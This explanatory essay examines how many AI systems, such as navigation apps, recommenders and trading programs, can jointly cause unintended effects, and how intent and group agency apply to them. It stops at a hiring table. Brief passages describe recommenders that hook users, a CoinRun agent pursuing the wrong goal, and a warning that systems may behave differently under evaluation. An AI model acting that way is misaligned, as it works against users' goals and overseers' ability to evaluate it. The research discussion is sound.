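# How many AI systems can jointly shape human choices and understanding without intent

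## Effects that many systems produce and none aims at

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now select the posts people read, set many of the prices they pay, plan the routes they drive and answer questions they once took to a colleague or a library. Separate companies build most of these systems, and each system does a narrow job. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether many systems, each working as its makers intended, can together cause lasting changes in what people choose, believe and understand, and whether anyone has to intend those changes. Scottish writers of the eighteenth century asked the same question about merchants and nations, and traffic engineers have asked it about drivers.

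In the broad sense, an AI system is software that turns information about a situation into a prediction, a recommendation, a text or an action. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from scripted customer-service bots to chatbots built on large language models. Developers train large language models on text to produce text, and most chatbots and most AI agents use them. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A recommender selects or ranks what a person sees, such as posts or products. A system's local objective is whatever its makers or users set it to achieve, such as a sale, a click, a helpful answer or a short drive.

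A joint effect is a result that many systems produce together and none would produce alone. It often builds up through a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes people's behaviour and that behaviour becomes the system's next input. For instance, today's recommendations shape the interests that tomorrow's recommendations respond to. A process may settle into a stable state, which it returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Some processes have several stable states. A tipping point is the value of some quantity beyond which the process moves from one stable state to another, as a marble does when pushed over the ridge between two hollows.

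### Braess's paradox

Suppose that 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, each following a navigation app designed to find the fastest route for its own driver. One route runs through A and the other through B. The road from Start to A takes one minute for every 100 cars on it, and the road from A to End always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. With 2,000 cars on each route, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody gains by switching.

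The city now opens a free road from A to B, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver whose app finds the new route goes from Start to A, across to B and on to End in 20 + 20.01 = 40.01 minutes, saving almost 25. Other apps find the same route. Once 2,500 drivers use the shortcut, their trip takes 65 minutes, as it did before the road opened. But the 1,500 drivers still on the old route through B now need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, so their apps send them over the shortcut too. In the end all 4,000 drivers use both congestible roads and need 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who returned to either of the old routes would need 85.

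The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described this effect in 1968. Its outcome is a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no one can do better by changing only their own choice. It is also stable, because if a hundred drivers were moved off the shortcut, their apps would route them back. A congestible road takes at most 40 minutes even with every car on it, which is less than 45, so the shortcut is faster whatever the other apps do. An app maker who foresaw this outcome could not help its customers by acting alone, because keeping them off the shortcut would make each of their trips five minutes longer.

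A short calculation explains how a string of improvements can end in a loss. For every road, add up the travel time with one car on it, with two cars, and so on up to the number actually there, and then add the results for all the roads:

Φ = Σₑ [tₑ(1) + tₑ(2) + … + tₑ(nₑ)],

where nₑ is the number of cars on road e and tₑ(k) is its travel time with k cars. When a driver changes route, Φ changes by exactly the amount by which that driver's own time changes. Every self-interested switch therefore lowers Φ, and because the drivers can arrange themselves in only finitely many ways, the switching has to stop somewhere. In the example Φ falls from 220,020 to 160,040, while the time that all the drivers together spend on the road rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes. The difference lies in the delay that each driver causes to the others, which counts towards the total but belongs to no app's local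 objective.

If the crossing takes s minutes, for any s between 5 and 25, then 200 × (25 − s) drivers use it and every trip takes 90 − s minutes. Each minute that engineers cut from the crossing therefore adds a minute to everyone's commute, with no tipping point. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that when travel times grow linearly with traffic, an added road can lengthen the total travel time at equilibrium by at most a third. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) likens the paradox to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

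### Navigation apps on real road networks

Drivers can produce such effects without any software. In Stuttgart, traffic failed to improve after road-building in 1969 until the city closed a section of new road. Traffic around Seoul sped up after an urban expressway was removed. These are before-and-after observations, and other things changed too. Some people stop making a trip when a road closes.

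The best evidence on the apps themselves comes from simulation. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, using road maps and GPS records from private cars. They requested routes for the simulated trips from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. In each run, a chosen share of cars followed a service's routes, while the rest took a randomly perturbed version of the fastest route, to imitate drivers with imperfect knowledge. The share rose from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

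As more cars followed the services, traffic gathered on fewer roads. At full adoption, cars collectively used 12 to 14 per cent fewer road segments in Florence than with no adoption, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. The effect on emissions depended on the city and the traffic. On quiet roads the services mostly reduced carbon dioxide. On busy roads they reduced it at low adoption, but the benefit often shrank as adoption grew. In Rome it reversed, and with Bing Maps emissions ended as much as 9.1 per cent above the level without any navigation service. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by about a fifth at full adoption. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel use into account in choosing each route, followed the same general pattern as the other services, so considering fuel use route by route did not ensure lower emissions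 for the city as a whole.

To find the cause, Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on an artificial grid. When all cars shared one origin and one destination, routes became less diverse but emissions kept falling. When two streams of traffic had to cross in the middle, the reduction in emissions levelled off as it had in the cities, because the concentrated streams interfered with each other.

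None of this is Braess's paradox in the strict sense, since nobody added a road. The researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated services did not respond to the jams they helped to cause. Cornacchia and colleagues conjecture that a full feedback loop would make the concentration worse, but live traffic data could also spread cars out by steering them around a jam. In Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, which the researchers cite, its routing reduced travel time by 6.5 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 per cent. For a decisive test on real roads, all of a city's drivers would have to cooperate, including those who use no app, and conditions would have to stay the same from one day to the next. So far, observers have documented only local congestion on real roads.

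### Invisible-hand explanations

Writers have long described order, or disorder, that nobody planned. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the natural ordering Tendency of Free Markets* reprints a 1776 passage in which Smith wrote that a man of business "intends only his own gain", but an invisible hand leads him to serve "an end which was no part of his intention". His contemporary Adam Ferguson held that nations stumble upon their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Liberty Fund notes that the economist Friedrich Hayek drew his notion of spontaneous order from Ferguson's remark.

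The philosopher Robert Nozick made the metaphor into a type of explanation. As he describes it in *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994), an invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that seems to require a designer arises from the interactions of agents who have no such pattern in mind. This can happen in two ways. In an equilibrium process, each part adjusts to its surroundings and so changes the surroundings of others, as the drivers do. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever doesn't fit. For example, if recommenders that hold people's attention poorly went out of business, the survivors would all hold attention well, even if no engineer had aimed at that.

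*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) credits a 1978 article by Edna Ullmann-Margalit with introducing the idea to the philosophical literature. Ullmann-Margalit draws a related distinction between aggregative explanations, which show how separate actions add up to a pattern, and evolutionary explanations, which account for a pattern's survival by what it does. In *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand to argue against social planning have failed to distinguish the two. The mistake is easy to make because a pattern that has survived competition may well be useful, even though one that merely results from separate actions may not be. Nozick likewise insists that the notion is descriptive, not normative. Braess's commuters, for example, lose fifteen minutes a day to a process that fits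 Nozick's definition exactly.

Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, argues that an outcome can have an invisible-hand explanation even if the agents who produce it foresee it, so long as they do not act in order to bring it about. Tieffenbach considers the usual account, which requires that the agents not have the outcome in mind at all, far too strict. The paper's example is John Millar's eighteenth-century account of the end of slavery. As conquest brought in more slaves, they worked further from the master's house and the cost of supervising them rose, until owners found it cheaper to offer rewards than to coerce. An owner might have noticed that slavery was ending, but Tieffenbach argues that the explanation is no weaker for this if it was not his reason for paying his workers. By the same reasoning, an engineer at a navigation company may know that the service crowds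 certain roads, and the crowding can still have an invisible-hand explanation. Whether such knowledge amounts to some kind of intent is a separate question.

Nozick points out that someone may set up incentives so that people who respond to them produce a certain pattern, which the designers can see but the people inside the institution cannot. This matters for software, where a claim that nobody intended a result has to be checked at every level, from the drivers and the apps to the companies behind the apps and the authority that built the road.

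### Schelling's model of segregation

Tolerant agents can produce a bad pattern, just as selfish ones can. They do so in Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, first published in 1969. In a version played with coins, pennies and dimes represent two groups of residents on a board of 64 squares. A resident is content if more than a third of the neighbours on the surrounding squares belong to the same group. The coins start out perfectly mixed, alternating like the colours of a chessboard, with the corners empty. A resident in the middle has eight neighbours, four from each group, and everyone is content.

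Next, twenty coins are removed at random and five are put back on random squares. This leaves a few residents with too few neighbours of their own kind, and each moves to the nearest empty square that has enough. Each move leaves the resident's former neighbours of the same kind with one fewer similar neighbour, so some of them drop below a third and move too. Each arrival also makes the new area more acceptable to others of the same kind. When the moving stops, the board has typically separated into patches of pennies and patches of dimes, with far more separation than any resident required.

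The mixed board was an unstable equilibrium. Nobody wished to move, but a modest disturbance set off moves that led away from it. The residents had no strong wish for separation, though an observer who saw only the final board would naturally infer one. Likewise, if a public has sorted itself into camps that read different news, that alone does not show that any recommender had separation as its objective.

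It is also a mistake to infer that a pattern was unintended because it could have arisen without intent. Mild preferences can segregate a board, but this does not establish that they segregated any actual city, where lenders, landlords and legislators have often deliberately pursued separation. Nozick uses the term "hidden-hand explanation" for an account in which a seemingly unplanned pattern turns out to be somebody's design. The same map can fit either account, and only evidence about what people did and why can decide between them.

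Writers on AI usually call such patterns emergent. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that nobody can deduce from the behaviour of the single parts. It adds that good behaviour by the parts does not guarantee a good result for the whole. The definition fits both models as long as "emergent" does not imply "inexplicable". Nobody can deduce the 80 minutes from one driver's rule alone, but anyone can calculate it exactly from the rule, the road map and the number of cars.

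### The 2010 flash crash

Both models are invented, but commentators on automated systems often cite a real event, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the regulators' report, which begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program sold at a pace equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

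High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within very short times, absorbed part of the selling at first. They then began buying contracts from one another and quickly reselling them, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised trading volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program set its pace by volume. At 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under one per cent of the level at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and the price steadied. Disruption continued elsewhere, and before 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

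Using records of every account that traded the contract, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it. The relation between high-frequency traders' holdings and price movements had not changed, though slower market makers did change their pattern. The same high-frequency trading behaviour had passed without incident on Monday but accompanied a collapse on Thursday, after a very large seller arrived. Together, all these intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed the seller's 75,000. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) had concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the two regulators, said in the 2010 statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit".

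The crash is a less clear example of harm without intent than its reputation suggests, though. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account had failed to convince everyone in the business, and researchers later disputed how aggressively the fund's program had sold. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty in the United States to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Prosecutors held that he had contributed to the crash, though how much remains in dispute. So at least one person in that market was practising deception while the programs interacted. The crash was also brief, and prices returned to roughly where they had been, with no sign of settling at a new level. It is good evidence that separately run programs can produce a large joint effect within minutes, but it provides little evidence about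 lasting effects.

### What a comparison can establish

The examples of roads, checkerboards and markets come from the study of complex systems, which are systems of many interacting parts. They show only that chatbots and recommenders could jointly cause harm without anyone aiming at it. *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), which applies the methods of physics to society, makes a similarly modest claim for models that simulate many agents. It says their strongest contribution to finance has been to demonstrate that familiar market patterns may emerge from interaction and feedback, without an outside shock that follows the same pattern. It also warns that many different settings of a model can reproduce the same facts, so a good fit does not identify the mechanism.

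One case gives reason to expect an effect in another, rather than just show that it is possible, only if the two match in their units, in how the units affect one another, and in the sign of the feedback. The sign is the easiest to overlook. On the roads, crowding makes a route less attractive, so feedback opposes each move and traffic settles into a stable pattern, though a poor one. On Schelling's board one departure provokes another, and in the flash crash selling led to more selling. These loops amplify change until something stops them. A recommender might do either, since a click leads to more of the same content while boredom makes further clicks less likely. Comparing it to a market crash can't show which effect is stronger.

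AI systems also differ from drivers, coins and most traders in their common ancestry. Thousands of agents may run on one model and so share its weaknesses, like genetically identical crops that a single disease can destroy. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty copies of one GPT model chose each day between two identical roads. Travel time on each road rose from about 20 minutes when nearly empty to 100 when full, so an even split would give everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers would see the same message and switch. The average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96 per cent of the agents now stayed on the crowded road to avoid the expected rush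 to the other one.

At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. The pattern was therefore not an equilibrium, unlike the outcome in Braess's example, but it lasted for all 100 rounds of the longest runs. Groups of twenty people who received the same warning averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, while 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size nearly always avoided it. Ezaki and colleagues attribute the jam to this sameness, though they did not test whether mixing different models in one population would reduce it. Sameness alone does not determine the size of the effect. Populations of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned the same way under the warning but lost only about three and five minutes, respectively, while a newer GPT model, at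 its default settings, crowded one road even without the warning.

Engineers can also redesign an AI system, which they can't do with a commuter. Replacing the warning with plain travel times broke the fixed pattern at once. The crowd first switched to the other road, and within about twenty rounds the average travel time had fallen to between 67 and 74 minutes. Giving the warning to about a quarter of the agents and plain travel times to the rest worked better than giving all of them either message. Financial regulators made a comparable repair after the flash crash, with rules that stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price swings by 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. A joint effect among machines is therefore stable only under a given design. But a repair needs someone who can see the whole pattern and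 has authority over enough of the parts, and none of the app makers in Braess's example is in that position.

Finally, people adapt to the AI systems around them. People change their behaviour when they learn of predictions about it, which Kertész and colleagues count among the main obstacles to any physics of society. Ezaki and colleagues observed adaptation in groups of twenty players that mixed people with GPT agents. As the number of agents rose from five to ten to fifteen, people chose the road the agents avoided 65, 83 and 91 per cent of the time. With fifteen agents, the whole group averaged 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for groups made up only of agents. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so the remaining delay fell mainly on the agents. In real life, it might fall on whoever had sent an agent to drive for them.

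The players managed this with little idea of how many of the others were machines. Asked afterwards, they guessed between 63 and 69 per cent on average, whether the true figure was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. They did not need to understand the agents, because they saw their travel time after every round and could try the other road if the trip was slow. A person who believes a chatbot about a point of history or a medical risk may never get such clear feedback.

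## What intent is, and whether a group of AI systems can have it

An engineer at a navigation company may know that the service crowds certain roads without wanting it to. Criminal law distinguishes direct from oblique intent. A person directly intends an outcome if they act to bring it about, as an end or as a means to one. They obliquely intend it if they don't want it but act knowing that it is almost certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) illustrates both with a bomber who wants to collect the insurance on an aircraft. He directly intends the payout and the explosion he needs to get it. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off, so he obliquely intends their deaths. By the same definition, the engineer obliquely intends the crowding if they know it is almost certain.

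Direct intent does not depend on how likely the result is. An assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is unlikely still directly intends to kill. Oblique intent does require near certainty, but for Ashton it is enough that the side effect is nearly certain if the plan succeeds. If the bomb has a one-in-ten chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, yet the bomber still obliquely intends their deaths, because they would die in any explosion that paid him. Likewise, a company that doubts its new recommender will keep people watching at night still obliquely intends their lost sleep if it knows they will lose sleep when the recommender works.

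*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) restates three conditions for direct intent set by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. The person wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The last condition rules out coincidences. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so agitated that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and killed him, but he did not hit the pedestrian in the belief that this might kill his uncle.

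### Testing whether an outcome was a reason

Wants and beliefs are hard to observe, especially in software, so computer scientists have tried to define intent by what an agent would do if circumstances were different. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, ask whether an outcome was one of the agent's reasons for acting. In their main example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car.

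Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 60, and he does not care about the car. Lighting the fire leaves him 40 better off, while doing nothing leaves him at 0. If he would receive the payout anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not light the fire, so the payout is a reason for lighting it. If something else would destroy the car anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car is a side effect.

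In symbols, let U measure how well things go for the agent, a be the act and b an alternative. A set of outcomes Y passes the test if

E[U | a] ≤ E[U | b, with Y fixed as a would have made it],

where E is the average over everything the agent is uncertain about. The payout and the car together also pass, since 40 ≤ 100, so Ward and colleagues count only sets with no superfluous member, which excludes the car again. Their rule also allows several weak reasons to add up. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to save tax, and no single benefit would be enough to persuade her. She intends all three, but not the newsletter that comes with the donation.

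Intent can also depend on circumstances. For example, a recommender might earn 1 if its user watches a video and 0 otherwise. The user is equally likely to want comedy or drama, but always watches addictive videos. Showing only addictive videos earns 1 every time, while showing only comedy earns ½ on average. If users who want drama were certain to watch whatever they were shown, comedy would do just as well, so a recommender that shows only addictive videos intends those users to watch. If a user falls asleep with the app running, the recommender gets its reward without intending that outcome, because nothing it did made a difference. Matching each user's taste would also earn 1 every time, so compared with that policy, the reward gives the recommender no reason to show addictive videos.

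Ward and colleagues built their definition of intent on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which first identifies what the agent meant to affect and then treats the best result the agent considers possible as the intended one. If a recommender system gets the most reward from sleeping users, the earlier definition implies that it intends people to watch only when they are asleep, which Ward and colleagues consider backwards.

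Under both definitions, what someone intends depends on which events the analyst treats as separate. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. The person who diverts the trolley intends only to hit the man if the analyst treats the hit and the death as separate events, but intends his death if the analyst treats them as one. Similarly, an analyst who treats "the user is hooked" and "the user keeps watching" as the same fact will find that a recommender intends to hook people, while an analyst who separates them may not.

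Ashton instead draws a definition from legal sources. Under this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it foresees that its action can cause the result and either aims at the result or has an alternative that is less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the last clause by arguing that courts cannot observe a defendant's aims and must infer them from choices. Read literally, though, the clause means that Bob directly intended to destroy Alice's car, since leaving the garage alone would have spared it. The definition therefore does not distinguish aiming at a harm from merely foreseeing it. The test of Ward and colleagues does, but it covers only direct intent, so oblique intent needs a separate check.

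Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision influences the outcome and the outcome influences how well the agent does by its own measure. If a navigation app's score depends only on its own drivers' times, the app cannot intend the delays it causes to other drivers. But a recommender scored on clicks meets both conditions if it makes people's tastes more predictable and predictable people click more. It could then intend that change in tastes, though meeting the conditions does not show that it does.

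### Designers, deployers and models

The intent behind a recommendation could lie with the people who designed the system, the company that runs it, or the model itself. In a Singapore case that Ashton discusses, a program traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after an exchange lost its market data. Because the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court considered what its programmer had known and intended when writing it. That approach is harder to apply to a system that learned its behaviour, because no programmer wrote it.

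A company's intent can change while its software stays the same. Suppose a company releases a recommender in good faith, and its researchers later establish that it is almost certainly narrowing users' interests. If the company keeps running it, the company obliquely intends the narrowing from then on, even if it never wanted that effect.

Oblique intent is harder to attribute when many companies contribute to an effect that would occur even if any one of them stopped. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who overfish until the stock collapses. A fisherman who has good reason to expect the others to overfish bears little blame, because his own restraint would probably change nothing. The fishermen taken as a single agent bear almost all of the blame, because together they could have saved the stock. The example concerns blame, but the reasoning also applies to oblique intent, which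 likewise requires that the agent's own act cause the outcome. Each navigation company may therefore know that a jam is coming, and obliquely intend the minutes its own cars add to it, without obliquely intending the whole jam.

### Systems that only learn from reward

The idea that a model itself can have intent is most doubtful for systems trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. A model-free learner does this without an internal model to predict the results of its actions. Once trained, it looks up an action for each situation.

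Ashton and Franklin argue that a system that cannot predict anything can still meet Duff's conditions. The reward takes the place of wanting. Training makes an action more likely because it tended to produce the rewarded outcome, and the finished system acts on the tendencies it learned. People also act intentionally out of habit, as when a driver changes gear without thinking. But such a system has beliefs only in a stretched sense, as Ashton and Franklin concede, and the law excuses people who act without awareness, such as sleepwalkers. As a compromise, they suggest that the system may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it.

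An experiment with the video game CoinRun reveals a weakness in the case for intent. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin, which in training always lay at the far right of the level. When they later put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that the program had not intended to get the coin. Programs trained with the coin in many different places did pursue it. The reward therefore reflects what the designers wanted, which may differ from what the trained system pursues. The experiment also counts against denying intent to all such programs, since both kinds learned from reward but only one ignored the coin.

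Ward and colleagues applied the same behavioural test to GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said the word, but continued when the user said "apple" instead. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. But the test works only if the experimenter changes nothing except the outcome, and the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have alerted the model to the danger.

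Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system functions like an intentional actor, without asking whether it is conscious. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition (starting things unprompted), commitment over time and coherence, then average the scores. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and an average of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. In a hypothetical example, a program that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which is level 3. Chiappetta and Mahari argue that developers can choose how intentional a system will be, because memory, planning and access to tools all affect its score.

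The proposal has not yet been validated, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. The average can also hide a lack of foresight, the quality that matters most. A system with no foresight and full marks for everything else would score 3.2 and reach level 3, although it could not have anticipated any of its effects. The score also describes a system's general capacity, not whether it intended a particular outcome. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates such qualities separately, giving a typical video recommender a high rating for pursuing goals but a very low one for reflecting on them. Crook defines a system as adversarial, whether or not it has intent, if it behaves as if its success depended on users acting against their own considered goals.

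### When a group is an agent

Even if no designer, company or model intends a joint effect, the systems might intend it together. Ordinary speech is a poor guide to whether they do. People say "we damaged the environment", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* treats it as an open question whether such damage is a genuine exercise of shared agency.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups are agents. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) explains that they require an agent to have representational states, such as beliefs; motivational states, such as desires; and a capacity to process both and act on them. A company can meet all three conditions. Its accounts and reports represent its situation, its adopted plans express its goals, and its procedures turn the two into decisions. Its members need not share those beliefs or goals.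 *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) accordingly treats the corporation as the model case of a collective that is itself an agent, with agency beyond the sum of its members'.

Ten navigation apps from ten companies that exchange no information are not a group agent on List and Pettit's conditions. Each app represents the traffic and has an objective, so each might count as an agent in a thin sense. But nothing in the arrangement represents a joint goal for the ten, and no procedure combines their objectives into one. At most, they share a representation of current traffic, since travel times reflect everyone's choices and every app uses them, much as traders use prices.

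*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as one agent if treating it as a single rational agent with a goal correctly predicts what its members jointly do, including after someone intervenes. One example is a common kind of learning program with two parts, a critic that tries to predict rewards accurately and an actor that chooses whatever the critic rates highly. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version with one decision, the two parts together act as one agent whose goal is to maximise the reward, even though neither part has that goal itself.

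How a group's members are connected makes a large difference to how well the group can be predicted as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who voted on how much their countries would pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences. Under median voting, treating each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with 88.6 per cent less error than assuming that nothing had changed. When one random citizen decided for each country, the same method did 9.3 per cent worse than that assumption. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, members that never respond to their circumstances cannot form an agent that does.

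This standard is much easier to meet than List and Pettit's. Traffic in Braess's example settles into the pattern with the lowest Φ, so an observer could predict the traffic by treating all 4,000 drivers as one agent whose goal is a low Φ, even though no driver or app calculates Φ and nothing on the roads represents it. By Ward and colleagues' test, even this imaginary agent would not intend the long commute. It would have just as much reason to send cars over the shortcut if the extra delay were going to happen anyway, so the delay is a side effect.

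A common goal is not enough to make a group agent either. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. Two separate agents can get stuck choosing 0, because an agent that switched alone would receive nothing. However, if each expects the other to adapt to its choice, they behave as one agent.

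Such reasoning may matter for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves. Thousands of agents running on one model could be closer to a group agent than ten unconnected apps are, but sharing a model does not guarantee this. When Ezaki and colleagues warned fifty copies of a GPT model about traffic, the copies created a jam that a single planner would have avoided.

### A marble, a thermostat and a committee

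A system can return to a stable state without having that state as its purpose. Gravity and the shape of a bowl fully explain why a marble rolls back to the bottom, and nothing in either represents where the bottom is. The traffic in Braess's example also returns to its long commutes when disturbed, which makes it easy to mistake that stable state for a purpose.

A thermostat is a harder case. It has a reading of the room's temperature, a setting, such as 20 degrees, and a switch that acts on the difference, which is a crude version of List and Pettit's three conditions. It even passes the behavioural test, because it turns the boiler off if someone warms the room with an electric heater. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that this version of their test may ascribe intent to a very broad range of adaptive systems. But the thermostat has only one means to its end, the boiler, and if that breaks,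 the thermostat keeps sending it the same signal.

Purpose is a matter of degree. A committee responsible for keeping the same room at 20 degrees has more of it than the thermostat because the committee can find new means to an end, act on forecasts and reconsider the end itself. If the boiler breaks, it can hire heaters, move the meeting or raise money for repairs. It can order fuel in the autumn because it expects a cold winter. After a complaint about the bills, it can settle on 18 degrees, and members who voted against the change will still carry it out.

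These differences suggest ways to test a population of AI systems for intent. An investigator can block the usual route to the joint effect and see whether the systems find another. If the city closes Braess's shortcut, drivers return to the old routes and to 65 minutes, whereas a group that aimed at long commutes would look for another way to lengthen them. The investigator can also publish a false figure for the city's total delay. Apps that respond only to their own drivers' travel times would not react, so a change in their behaviour would suggest that something in the group represents the total and acts on it. The evidence would be stronger if systems gave up part of their local objectives to keep the pattern going, for example by keeping their own customers on a slow road with nothing to gain from it. Messages between the systems about the joint effect would be the clearest evidence.

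The traffic experiment by Ezaki and colleagues comes close to such a test. Their jam broke up once plain travel times replaced the warning, so the warning had kept it in place, not a shared aim. Still, no single observation is decisive, because a committee with a real purpose may be too incompetent to find a second way to achieve it, and a designer may have programmed a backup into systems that represent nothing about the group.

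### Whether intent is needed, and whether it is there

Braess's commute proves that a joint effect can occur without intent, but not that intent was absent in a particular case, just as the fact that some fires are accidental does not clear Bob. To rule intent out, an investigator has to consider the designers, the companies, the models and the group separately, because each requires different evidence. For a company, the investigator can apply the test of Ward and colleagues by looking at the designs it rejected. If the company turned down a design that would have earned just as much without the effect, then the effect, or something that depended on it, was probably among its reasons for the choice.

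The opposite mistake is to find one person with bad intent and assume that the whole effect depended on them. Navinder Sarao's guilty plea establishes that he meant to mislead other traders, but it doesn't show whether the flash crash would have happened without him.

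## When many decision-makers rely on similar models

The drivers in Braess's example slowed one another down, and the traders in the flash crash reacted to one another's orders. Systems that never respond to one another can also have a joint effect if they all make the same mistakes. This can happen in a monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. Warnings about algorithmic monoculture have often concerned sudden shocks. For example, lenders with similar credit models may all fail at once when the economy changes, but monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions.

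### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use a ranking from an outside vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but every customer receives the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

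Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate two competing firms' recruiters are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that would improve each firm's hiring, whatever the other firm does. Yet the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their recruiters. The result holds if a ranking's first choice is better on average than its second, even when an independent ranking has a different first choice, and if a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone down because each driver does better by taking it.

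A small example using the Mallows model, one of their ranking models, shows how this happens. Ann is the best of three candidates, Ben is second and Cal is third, and both firms care only about hiring Ann. When recruiters rank the candidates, each pair in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so they produce the correct ranking 38 per cent of the time and the exact reverse 5 per cent of the time. The algorithm is slightly more accurate, because each wrong pair divides a ranking's probability by 2.2. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently.

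| Rankings used | Each firm's chance of hiring Ann | Chance that either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use recruiters | 44.2% | 88.4% |
| One firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% with the algorithm, 43.1% with recruiters | 89.4% |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 43.8% | 87.6% |

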